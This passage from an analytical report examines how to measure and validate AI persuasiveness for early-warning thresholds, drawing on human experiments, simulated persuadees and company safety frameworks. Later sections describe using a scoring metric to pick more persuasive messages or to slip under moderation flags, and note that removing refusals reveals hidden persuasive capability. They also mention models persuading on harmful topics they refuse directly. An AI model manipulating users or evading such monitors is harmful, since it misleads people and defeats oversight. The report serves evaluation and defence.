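In an invented example, four people read a message, and their ratings change by 0, 4, 8 and 12 points. Four similar people in a control group read nothing, and their ratings change by −6, −2, 2 and 6 points. The average effect is therefore 6 points, but two very different sets of individual effects fit these figures.

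| Reader | Observed change | If effects are equal (drift + effect) | If effects are unequal (drift + effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | −6 + 6 | 6 + (−6) |
| Ben | 4 | −2 + 6 | 2 + 2 |
| Carla | 8 | 2 + 6 | −2 + 10 |
| Dev | 12 | 6 + 6 | −6 + 18 |

In one account, the message moved everyone by 6 points and the rest of the change was drift. In the other, it moved Dev by 18 points and pushed Ann 6 points the wrong way. Both accounts use the same four drift values but assign them to different people. Even a huge control group couldn't show which account is right, because it would show how much people drift in general but not how much Ann or Dev would have drifted without the message.

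The data do limit how much individual effects can vary. If changes have a standard deviation of *s*<sub>1</sub> in the persuaded group and *s*<sub>0</sub> in the control group, the standard deviation of the effects must lie between |*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>| and *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>0</sub>. Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub> are both about 4.5 points, so the limits are 0 and 8.9, and the two accounts in the table are the extremes. With a more realistic standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the limits are 0 and 40, a range too wide to be of much use to a researcher.

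### Group averages and interactions

Researchers can instead estimate average effects for groups they define before anyone reads the message, such as people under 40 or supporters of one party. Random assignment works within each group as it does in the whole sample. A difference in effects between groups is called an interaction.

Groups can differ in two ways that matter for different purposes. Suppose message R moves younger readers by 8 points and message S moves them by 6, while older readers move by 5 and 3 points. Younger readers are more receptive, but R is 2 points better for everyone. If older readers instead move by 3 points after R and 5 after S, the better message depends on the reader's age. The interaction between message and group measures this:

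$$(\tau_{\text{young},R}-\tau_{\text{young},S})-(\tau_{\text{old},R}-\tau_{\text{old},S})$$

Here τ is the average effect of a message in a group. The interaction is 2 − 2 = 0 in the first case and 2 − (−2) = 4 in the second. A campaign would gain by sending different messages to the two groups only in the second case.

Detecting an interaction takes a far larger sample than detecting an average effect. Suppose *N* people are split evenly between a message and a control condition, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect then has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*. If the sample also divides evenly into two groups, each group's effect is estimated from half as many people, which multiplies its standard error by √2. The interaction is the difference between the two groups' effects, and subtracting one noisy estimate from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again,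 giving 4σ/√*N*. A study needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the average effect, and even more if the interaction is smaller, as it usually is.

The following table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points and an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

| What the study tries to detect | True size in points | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 6 | 350 |
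| Difference in effect between two groups | 6 | 1,400 |
| Difference in effect between two groups | 3 | 5,600 |
| Difference in effect between two groups | 1.5 | 22,300 |

Adjusting for people's initial ratings reduces all these numbers, but the fourfold ratio remains.

### How differently groups respond

Much of the evidence that groups respond alike comes from political science. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) uses a series of randomised trials to argue that partisans on both sides change their views roughly in parallel when they receive new information. In its strongest form, the claim is that everyone moves in the same direction by about the same amount. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 campaign advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people and found small effects whichever party the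 viewers supported.

Groups can move in parallel even if the individuals within them respond differently. If each party contained equal numbers of Anns, Bens, Carlas and Devs, both parties would move by 6 points on average even if the unequal account were true. Coppock's results make it unlikely that a metric could predict much from party alone, but they leave open whether some other characteristic would work better.

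Studies have found some differences in who is persuaded. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot changed their views more than average, though people who already agreed had less room to move. Akbulut and colleagues also found differences between countries. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser that was sometimes wrong. Those who scored high on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best.

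These are differences in receptiveness, and they don't show that different people need different arguments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) looked at both in two experiments with about 1,800 people each. GPT-4 argued against participants' own views on immigration or school education, using a generic message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn argument or a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws reasons for change out of the participant. Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

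All four strategies sometimes moved people with certain initial views further than others. Within each group, however, the strategies' effects generally did not differ significantly. This is consistent with one group being more receptive while the same message is best for everyone. The evidence is limited, because even with the whole sample the experiments could reliably detect only differences between strategies of more than about 1.5 points. Within the smaller groups, even larger differences could have gone undetected.

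### Does tailoring a message help?

Experiments on microtargeting, which tailors messages to the recipient's characteristics, test for interactions indirectly, because tailoring can only help if different messages work best for different people. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave participants' demographic and political details to GPT-4, which wrote a message for each person on the spot. Other participants read a message tailored to a false profile or the best message GPT-4 could write without a profile. The table gives the effects in percentage points, relative to a control group.

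| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to a false profile | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| **Weighted average** | **4.83** | **3.12** | **6.20** |

On average, tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than untailored ones. The p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. Using more details about the reader didn't help significantly either. Age was the only characteristic that significantly changed the effect of tailored messages, which moved people aged 46 or older more than younger people.

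One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts suggest is that GPT-4 oversimplifies demographic groups and so writes stereotyped messages. This would also be a problem for automated metrics, because a simulated persuadee given the same profile might respond according to the same stereotype and be persuaded by a tailored message that real members of the group find off-putting.

Tailoring did help slightly in the much larger 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried adding the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the chatbot's prompt, training models on conversations that included personal data, and giving such data to the reward model that chose replies. Together these three methods added 0.43 points to the persuasion effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence added 2.3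 points over a basic prompt.

A small gain could mean that people differ little in which arguments suit them, or that models are bad at predicting the differences. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the earlier formula for choosing the best of 12 messages, 1.63*r*σ, multiplies the metric's accuracy (*r*) by the spread (σ). Here, σ is the spread in how well the messages suit one particular person, beyond how well they work on average. A gain of about 0.43 points could come from a spread of 0.5 points that the metric predicts fairly well (*r* = 0.5) or a spread of 3 points that it predicts very badly (*r* = 0.09).

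Targeting seems to work better when data from people guide the choice of message. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, combined message pretests with machine learning to find messages that suited particular groups. On some issues, this was more persuasive than one message for everyone. MIT News reported that targeting on a single attribute gained as much as targeting on several. Broad groups may therefore differ in useful ways, but this study gives little support for predicting reactions from a detailed personal profile.

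### Why studies of personality reach a different result

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that personalised messages are clearly more influential. In the first experiments, GPT-3 wrote iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as extraverts and introverts. Participants compared the two advertisements on an 11-point scale and completed a personality questionnaire.

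Among 120 participants, each standard deviation increase in extraversion was associated with a 0.40 standard deviation stronger preference for the extravert advertisement. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29. In a second sample of 471 people, the three figures fell to between 0.16 and 0.29. Agreeableness had no significant effect in either sample.

These results don't directly contradict those on political messages, because participants judged which advertisement was more effective. As with message pretests, such judgments may not match changes in belief. Participants also compared tailored advertisements only with each other, so an extravert who preferred the extravert advertisement to the introvert one might have liked an untailored one just as much. In the experiment on political messages, too, messages tailored to the correct profile did somewhat better than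 those tailored to a false one, significantly so on NATO, but the untailored message had the highest average effect. Matched messages may therefore do better than mismatched ones mainly because a mismatch makes a message less persuasive.

Teeny and Matz replied that the null result was to be expected because Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographics rather than rich psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that other methods may find an advantage. But they point out that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, that campaigns can obtain such data, and that their experiment measured attitude change, unlike several studies cited against it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) again found that advertisements were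 more persuasive when matched to personality, even when pop-ups warned people about the targeting. An experiment that measured beliefs and compared personality-matched messages with both mismatched and untailored ones would help settle the dispute.

### Predicting reactions from a profile

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) proposed testing whether a model can predict if a person with given demographic characteristics would find an argument convincing. The paper treats this as a proxy for the model's ability to microtarget.

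This proxy has the same weakness as pretests that collect opinions about messages. A model can use the fact that most older voters support higher pensions to predict that they will like an argument for higher pensions, even if the argument changes nobody's mind.

Profiles did not consistently improve predictions in PUPPET, but they did in *Ψ-Bench*. *Ψ-Bench* took real debates, removed the last message by the person being persuaded, and had a simulated person write a replacement. An LLM judge then scored the result. Given one debate that had really persuaded the person and one that had not, the scores put the successful one higher 60.5% of the time without a profile and 66.9% with one, where guessing would give 50%. The simulated person could presumably still read the real person's earlier messages, so this is partly outcome prediction of the kind that helped the models in PUPPET.

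*Ψ-Bench* also had the same persuader talk with real people and with simulated versions of them, and found similar average scores for the two groups. This supports using the simulation to estimate an average, but it doesn't show that each simulated person reacted like their real counterpart.

### Following beliefs message by message

Most studies ask people to rate their belief only before and after a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built PersuasionTrace, a platform that also collects a rating after every message from the persuader, in this case GPT-5. An algorithm sorted 84 of these belief histories into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster barely changed their beliefs, with an average shift of 0.04 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 people in the other shifted by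 0.44 on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved partly back.

The algorithm would split even a population that had no distinct types, so these clusters don't establish that people are either stubborn or persuadable. If a bell curve is split at its middle, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. A single bell curve with a standard deviation of about 25 points would therefore produce the observed gap of 40 points, and that is close to the standard deviation of 22.4 for changes in PUPPET. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that overall movement largely drives the clusters and that finer distinctions need more data. The clusters also describe people after the conversation, so they can't by themselves predict who will move.

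The researchers then built a simulated persuadee that explicitly tracks its beliefs. It starts with a small network of related beliefs, for example that short videos reduce attention span and that social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each message from the persuader into separate claims. Each claim strengthens or weakens beliefs, depending on its relevance to them and its use of logic, emotion or authority. Every simulated person is susceptible to one of these three styles. The network then updates the connected beliefs, and a language model writes a reply based on the updated beliefs.

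The human data offer little support for those three types. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in a sample of 32 people and in 750 earlier debates. But this average tendency doesn't show an interaction between person and style, in which some people respond to authority and others to emotion.

An LLM judge gave the new persuadee's behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulated persuadee. But the new persuadee was hardly better than the ordinary one at predicting what people did. Moore and colleagues compared its final beliefs with those of real people who had started with similar beliefs, and found an average error of 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary persuadee. The test used only 76 people and one claim, and the researchers treat the result as a pilot.

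Using a real person with similar starting beliefs as the predictor gave an error of 0.151, slightly worse than both simulations. This benchmark is easy to beat, because one person's answer is as subject to chance as the answer it is supposed to predict. If the benchmark compared single people and the differences between them were roughly normal, predicting the average of many similar people would have given an error of about 0.11. A metric can therefore match a human predictor and still capture little about individuals.

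### When the ranking of models depends on the audience

A single ranking of models holds for everyone if all groups respond alike, or if some groups are more receptive to every model. If different models suit different audiences, the ranking can change with the people in the sample. In a hypothetical case, model G persuades younger people more than model H does, but H persuades older people more, so the ranking can depend on the ages of the people sampled.

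| Model | Effect on younger people | Effect on older people | Average if half are young | Average if a quarter are young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| H | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.75 |

G ranks first when more than 40% of the audience is young. A metric that perfectly reproduced the ranking from a young sample would therefore wrongly put G first for an older electorate. Real samples aren't perfectly representative. Hackenburg and Margetts, for example, note that their participants leaned liberal and Democratic.

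The evidence on parallel persuasion suggests that such reversals are uncommon between broad political groups, but researchers would struggle to detect them among closely matched models. If one model leads by 1 point in one group and trails by 1 point in another, the interaction is 2 points. By the calculation above, a study would need about 12,500 people to detect it reliably, roughly the number Chen and colleagues recruited in August 2025 to compare the average effects of four models.

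Dementaviciute and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between the model rankings from their easy-to-persuade and hard-to-persuade simulated personas. This illustrates how rankings could reverse between audiences, but simulated audiences are not evidence about people. The correlation is also not clearly different from zero, and each persona's ranking used only 40 conversations per model, so noise could explain much of the disagreement.

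In PersuasionTrace, Moore and colleagues compared five frontier models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. They ran 405 conversations for each combination of persuader and simulated persuadee. The naive persuader ranked second of six with an ordinary simulated persuadee, first with one whose prompt described a belief network, and last with one that actually updated such a network.

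## Which level of prediction an early warning needs

An early-warning indicator is a measurement meant to signal a rise in capability or risk before harm reveals it. For AI persuasion, the level of prediction needed depends on the decision the warning informs. A developer checking whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one needs only a correct ranking of the two models' average persuasiveness. A moderator looking for users whom a chatbot has misled needs predictions about individual conversations, which even a correct ranking of models doesn't provide.

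| Decision | Level | What the metric must get right | An error that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a new model because it persuades more than the last | Model | The order of the averages | Overstating every model's effect by the same amount |
| Declare that a model has crossed a limit | Model | The size of the average effect | Random errors on single messages |
| Flag conversations for review | Message | Which conversations changed, or may change, a user's mind | An error shared by all conversations, if the service runs one model |
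| Protect people who are easily persuaded | Group or person | The effect on those people | Errors about everyone else |

Comparing a new model with an old one is the easiest of these tasks, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out. But a developer who only compares each release with the previous one can miss a slow rise in persuasiveness. If every release adds 0.5 points, no single increase is large enough to notice, but twelve releases add 6 points. Comparing every release with one fixed older model avoids this problem.

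Flagging conversations is much harder, partly because harmful ones are probably rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a metric catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Moderators would receive 800 correct flags and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

### Why a limit needs the right size

Persuasion effects of 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 points rank three models in the same order as effects of 5, 9 and 15 points. If the limit is 12 points, all three models are below it in the first set, but the third model is above it in the second. A metric that predicted the first set when the second was true would have a rank correlation of 1 and an ordinary correlation of 0.99, but it would miss the only model that crossed the limit.

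Even a calibrated metric leaves some uncertainty. Suppose it predicts an effect of 11 points for a new model, and its errors across earlier models were roughly normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The probability that the true effect exceeds 12 points is then:

$$P(\text{effect} > 12) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{12 - 11}{1.5}\right) \approx 0.25$$

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A developer who treats a prediction of 11 as "below the limit" will therefore be wrong for one in four such models. Scoring more messages won't help much if most of the error comes from biases that differ between models. The true probability may be higher or lower if the new model is stronger than all the calibration models.

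### False alarms and misses

Whether a 25% probability justifies an alarm depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss. If the limit has been crossed with probability *p*, staying silent has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>M</sub>, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>F</sub>. The alarm is worthwhile when:

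$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The next table converts this rule into the predicted effect at which the alarm should sound, for a limit of 12 points.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Lowest probability that justifies an alarm | Alarm point if the metric's error is 1.5 | Alarm point if the error is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 times | 25% | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 times | 9% | 10.0 | 8.0 |
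| 30 times | 3% | 9.2 | 6.5 |

A less accurate metric needs a lower alarm point, which produces more false alarms. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. An alarm set at 8 points would go off even for an average chatbot, so it would give a developer very little information.

A false alarm does much more harm if it delays a release by months than if it only triggers an experiment on people. In the example, suppose that experiment gives an effect of 11.2 points with a standard error of 0.5. Combining this result with the metric's prediction, each weighted by its precision, reduces the probability of exceeding the limit from 25% to about 4%. Even a developer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm could then call off the alarm.

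An early warning also has to leave time to act. If persuasion effects were rising by 2 points a year and the next assessment were six months away, the alarm point would have to drop another point, from 10 to 9.

### What current frameworks ask for

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for developers of the most advanced models on the European market. The code is voluntary, but its drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu that following it gives developers a way to meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks under the code, including harmful manipulation. They estimate each risk's likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy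 Analysis* (2025) notes that they must also develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world.

A ranking can't show whether a risk is acceptable, because even the least persuasive model on the market might be too dangerous. The code therefore implies predicting the size of each model's persuasive effect. A scenario about a particular audience, such as first-time voters or people in debt, also needs an estimate for that group. Parts of the AI Act also concern groups. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, it bans AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

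Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be large enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This again implies predicting the size of a model's overall effect, on behaviour as well as beliefs. The definition contains no number, and Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory.

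Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may lower them or test more often if progress speeds up. When it updates a model, it first uses evidence such as the model's size and general benchmark results to check whether capabilities have changed enough to need a new assessment. That evidence could miss a model that post-training has made more persuasive but not more capable in general. However, the company may also run lighter versions of its risk evaluations at this stage, including automated ones, and a persuasion metric would be useful there.

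Google DeepMind's published evidence on manipulation comes from human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study by Akbulut and colleagues alongside the critical capability level, and the same methods produced the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card. The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after a conversation with the odds after reading one-sided information cards. If 20% of readers switch sides, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 33% of chatbot users switch, the odds are about 0.5, so the odds ratio is about 2.

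An odds ratio doesn't show how many people the chatbot moved. A rise from 2% to 4% also gives a ratio of about 2, but it means 2 more people in every 100 instead of 13. The ratio doesn't show how far they moved either, because a person who goes from 49 to 51 on the belief scale counts as switching sides just like one who goes from 10 to 90. It also depends on the cards, which were unusually persuasive in the health experiments and so made the chatbot look weaker. To turn such ratios into a limit, a developer would have to fix the comparison and state the underlying percentages.

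A single limit for all contexts would also be hard to justify. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in one subject didn't predict those in another. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for handling severe risks, tracked persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stated that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria but didn't specify which ones they fail.

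The company now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. These measures depend on what particular users do and what their conversations contain, which implies a need for predictions about individual messages. They don't include a threshold of persuasiveness above which a model would automatically need stronger safeguards.

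The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from the risks it marks for further research. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now leave persuasion to society and regulators, or to its own usage rules. The decision may not be final, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework after a model neared its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

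For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI uses a procedure that would suit persuasion well. As in the example above, automated tests with "indicative thresholds" give the first warning, and slower, more expensive studies, some with human experts, check the results.

### When an average ranking is enough

A first warning can reasonably be based on average effects alone, because it only has to prompt a closer look, not identify who is at risk. Average effects also matter in themselves, since a small shift across millions of users could change an election. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

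A higher average usually means more extreme cases. Suppose the effects on individuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points. Raising the average effect from 6 to 9 points then raises the share of people who move by more than 20 points from 4% to 8.5%. If models differ only in their averages, ranking them by average effect also ranks them by how many people they move by a large amount.

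But the spread can also change. If the average stays at 6 points and the standard deviation rises from 8 to 10, the share of people who move by more than 20 points doubles to 8%. Raising the average by 3 points would increase that share by about as much, but a ranking by averages would not show the change in spread.

The difference is even clearer if the harm falls on a small group. One model might move everyone by 6 points, while another moves 95% of people by 5 points and the other 5% by 25 points. Both have an average effect of 6 points. If only shifts of more than 20 points lead people to do something dangerous, such as stopping a medication, the first model endangers no one and the second endangers 50,000 of every million users.

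Nobody can observe effects on individuals, so an evaluator would have to suspect in advance which group was vulnerable. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a sample with 1,000 people in each condition would include about 50 of its members per condition. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated effect on that group has a standard error of 4 points, which is precise enough to detect an effect of 25 points but not to distinguish 10 from 5. Evaluators who want to protect a small group need to recruit extra members of it. Akbulut and colleagues leave manipulation aimed at vulnerable people to future work.

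### Models that can persuade but refuse

A score that counts refusals as failures can fall while the danger rises. Suppose an old model always complies and moves people by 9 points, while its successor complies only 20% of the time but moves people by 15 points when it does. The score would fall from 9 to 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. But anyone who found a way around the refusals would have a model that moves people by 15 points.

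Refusals distort real persuasion rankings in this way. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that five of the seven academic studies behind their nine methods didn't mention refusals. They warn that a single low score can give a false sense of safety, and advise regulators to ask what the model had to do and how the evaluators scored refusals.

Both numbers in the example are useful, but for different decisions. The 3 points measure how persuasive the model is in ordinary use, while the 15 points measure how persuasive it could be for someone who removes its safeguards. For its tracked risks, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats even that result as a lower bound on the model's capability. Developers can run such tests before the final safety training. Outside evaluators usually have access only to the finished model, so they can at best report how often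 it complied and how persuasive it was when it did.

The second figure can be misleading if a model complies only with the milder requests. Its 15 points might then come from claims that people accept easily, and be weak evidence about the claims it refused to argue for. Refusing one kind of request also doesn't show that a model will avoid persuasion in general. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often tried to persuade people on harmful topics that the models would refuse to help with directly.

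### Simulated people who change their minds too easily

Simulated persuadees can react far more strongly than people do, so limits are especially hard to apply to them. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, such as using less single-use plastic. They tested about 1,200 American adults, a similar number of simulated people with the same traits, and a third group with computer-generated profiles. Everyone either chatted with a language model or read a fixed text.

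Both artificial groups changed their stance significantly, while the real people hardly did. The simulations based on real participants came closer to the human results but still overstated them. A developer who compared such scores directly with a limit would raise many false alarms.

People move by around 9 points in political conversations but barely moved in this study, so simulated scores corrected using political topics would still have predicted a shift here. Halving the scores would work only if simulations always doubled the true effect. The study compared forms of persuasion, not models, so it doesn't show whether simulated people would rank models correctly.

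Simulated people who agree too readily can also hide differences between models. If they move almost to the top of the scale whichever model talks to them, a model that moves real people by 15 points will score about the same as one that moves them by 9. Dementaviciute and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of their comparison. Exaggerated scores can therefore cause missed warnings as well as false alarms.

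### Changing minds and changing behaviour

When researchers have checked metrics against people, they have mostly measured beliefs or opinions, but much of the concern about AI persuasion is about what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots asked participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

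The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the first, they also led participants to give about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it had a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, the correlation was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

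These correlations are based on few data points, so their approximate 95% intervals are wide, from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. Noise in the measured effects also pulls the correlations towards zero, but it is unlikely to fully explain why they are so weak. In the second experiment, the published test for differences in signing between the strategies (a chi-squared of 22.4 with 7 degrees of freedom) implies a reliability of about 1 − 7/22.4 = 0.69. Even if attitudes and behaviour agreed perfectly, the expected correlation would be at most √0.69, or 0.83. The data are evidence against perfect agreement but can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

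It is still unknown whether a ranking of models by attitude change also holds for behaviour, because neither figure is a correlation across models. The first mixes differences between five models with differences between conversation types, and the second compares only strategies.

The results for individual strategies are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling chatbots to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but had about the same effect on signing as those prompts. In the second, this strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign. Its effect on signing was 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. A metric that counts factual claims would probably have scored the information strategy highest in the second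 experiment, even though it produced the fewest signatures.

A possible reason, based on an exploratory analysis, is that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An indicator based on belief change would miss a model that is good at getting supporters to act.

This conflicts with O'Keefe's meta-analysis, in which the message that did better on attitudes usually did better on behaviour too. The studies measured different behaviours and used different methods of persuasion, so both results could be right. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the participants were paid to take part. But until researchers compare more models on both outcomes, a warning about behaviour should use a metric calibrated against behaviour.

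### Metrics that help choose more persuasive messages

Message-level metrics carry a risk that pure model rankings don't. A metric that identifies the messages most likely to sway people can help propagandists as well as moderators. The 2025 experiments showed that selecting messages this way works on real people, since chatbots became more persuasive when a reward model chose their replies.

Even a weak metric could make a model more persuasive if it is used to choose among the model's messages. The earlier figures for the best LLM judge on Anthropic's data suggest a correlation of about 0.2 with the true effects of arguments. In the 2024 experiment on model size, the messages' effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. By the formula for choosing the best of 12, such a judge would add about 1.63 × 0.2 × 3.4 = 1.1 points. This rough estimate combines two studies, and the gain would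 be smaller for models whose messages vary less in their effects.

Access to a metric also makes it easier to avoid detection. If a platform flags every message that scores above 70, someone with a copy of the metric can write many versions of a message and send only those that score lower. They could also use a second metric to pick the most persuasive of these. The platform's flags would then become less reliable even though the metric hadn't changed.

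Developers can reduce this risk by publishing models' average scores and keeping the trained scorer private, though outsiders then can't check the scorer's accuracy. For reviewing finished conversations, a metric that relies mainly on the user's replies is safer, because it is little help to someone choosing between unsent drafts.

Choosing between messages may help less when the goal is to change behaviour. In the petition experiments, the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 percentage points in their effects on signing, and even the weakest had a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle for anyone trying to influence behaviour is getting people to talk to the chatbot. However, they compared whole strategies, and single messages within one strategy may differ more.

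## How to test a metric at the level where it will be used

A validation study should test a metric on the decision it will inform. The design below uses written messages to test how well a metric works for ranking models and for choosing between drafts from one model.

Researchers should start by holding constant everything that can change a score, including the judge model, its instructions, the topics and the treatment of refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues used dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, which stay the same when the developer releases an update. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the rankings from Rationale and MakeMeSay barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. For Benign Request the correlation was only 0.73, so a validation of that method with one judge may not hold for the other.

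### Choosing the models

*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (Wei, 2019) recommends testing a metric on at least five systems built in different ways, including variants of one system, such as copies trained on less data. For persuasion, the most useful variants would be versions of one model that differ only in post-training, because a metric that only tracks capability would probably fail to distinguish them.

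Five models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. Even with fifteen, the standard error is 0.27 (1/√14), so a rank correlation must exceed roughly 0.52 to be significant. With thirty, the standard error would fall to 0.19 and the threshold to roughly 0.36.

Researchers should test a metric on at least some models released after they fixed it. Suppose a developer tries nine metrics on fifteen models, and none of the metrics is related to persuasion. If their errors are independent, the best of the nine will still have an expected correlation of about 0.40 with the human ranking (1.49 × 0.27) by chance. On new models, its expected correlation is zero. Using new models also reduces the risk that a judge was trained on the human results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists such memorisation among the reasons simulated participants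 can look more accurate than they are.

The study should also include texts that make no attempt to persuade, because without them it could miss a metric's tendency to predict effects that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found the same problem in 15 further studies. The effects predicted by four general-purpose models correlated at 0.54 to 0.70 with those in people, but the models correctly identified only 2 to 5 cases in which people showed no effect. A model trained to simulate people identified 14.

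Realistic answers from simulated people can't replace this test. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that realism is a weak guide to whether a simulation estimates effects correctly, which researchers can check only against interventions with known effects on people.

### How many people and how many messages

To compare two models, a study with 80% power at the 5% significance level needs this many people per model:

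$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of outcomes and δ is the true gap between the models. The table uses σ = 20 points.

| True gap in points | People per model | Total for fifteen models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,100 | 377,000 |
| 1 | 6,300 | 94,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 700 | 10,500 |
| 5 | 250 | 3,800 |

The number of messages also matters. With 30 messages per model and a standard deviation of 3 points between messages from the same model, the choice of messages alone gives the gap between two models a standard error of 0.77 points (3 × √(2/30)). Even with unlimited readers, detecting a gap of 1 point would take about 140 messages per model.

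Researchers also have to decide how many people read each message. The next table compares four ways of dividing each model's 1,600 readers among its messages, using the same standard deviations.

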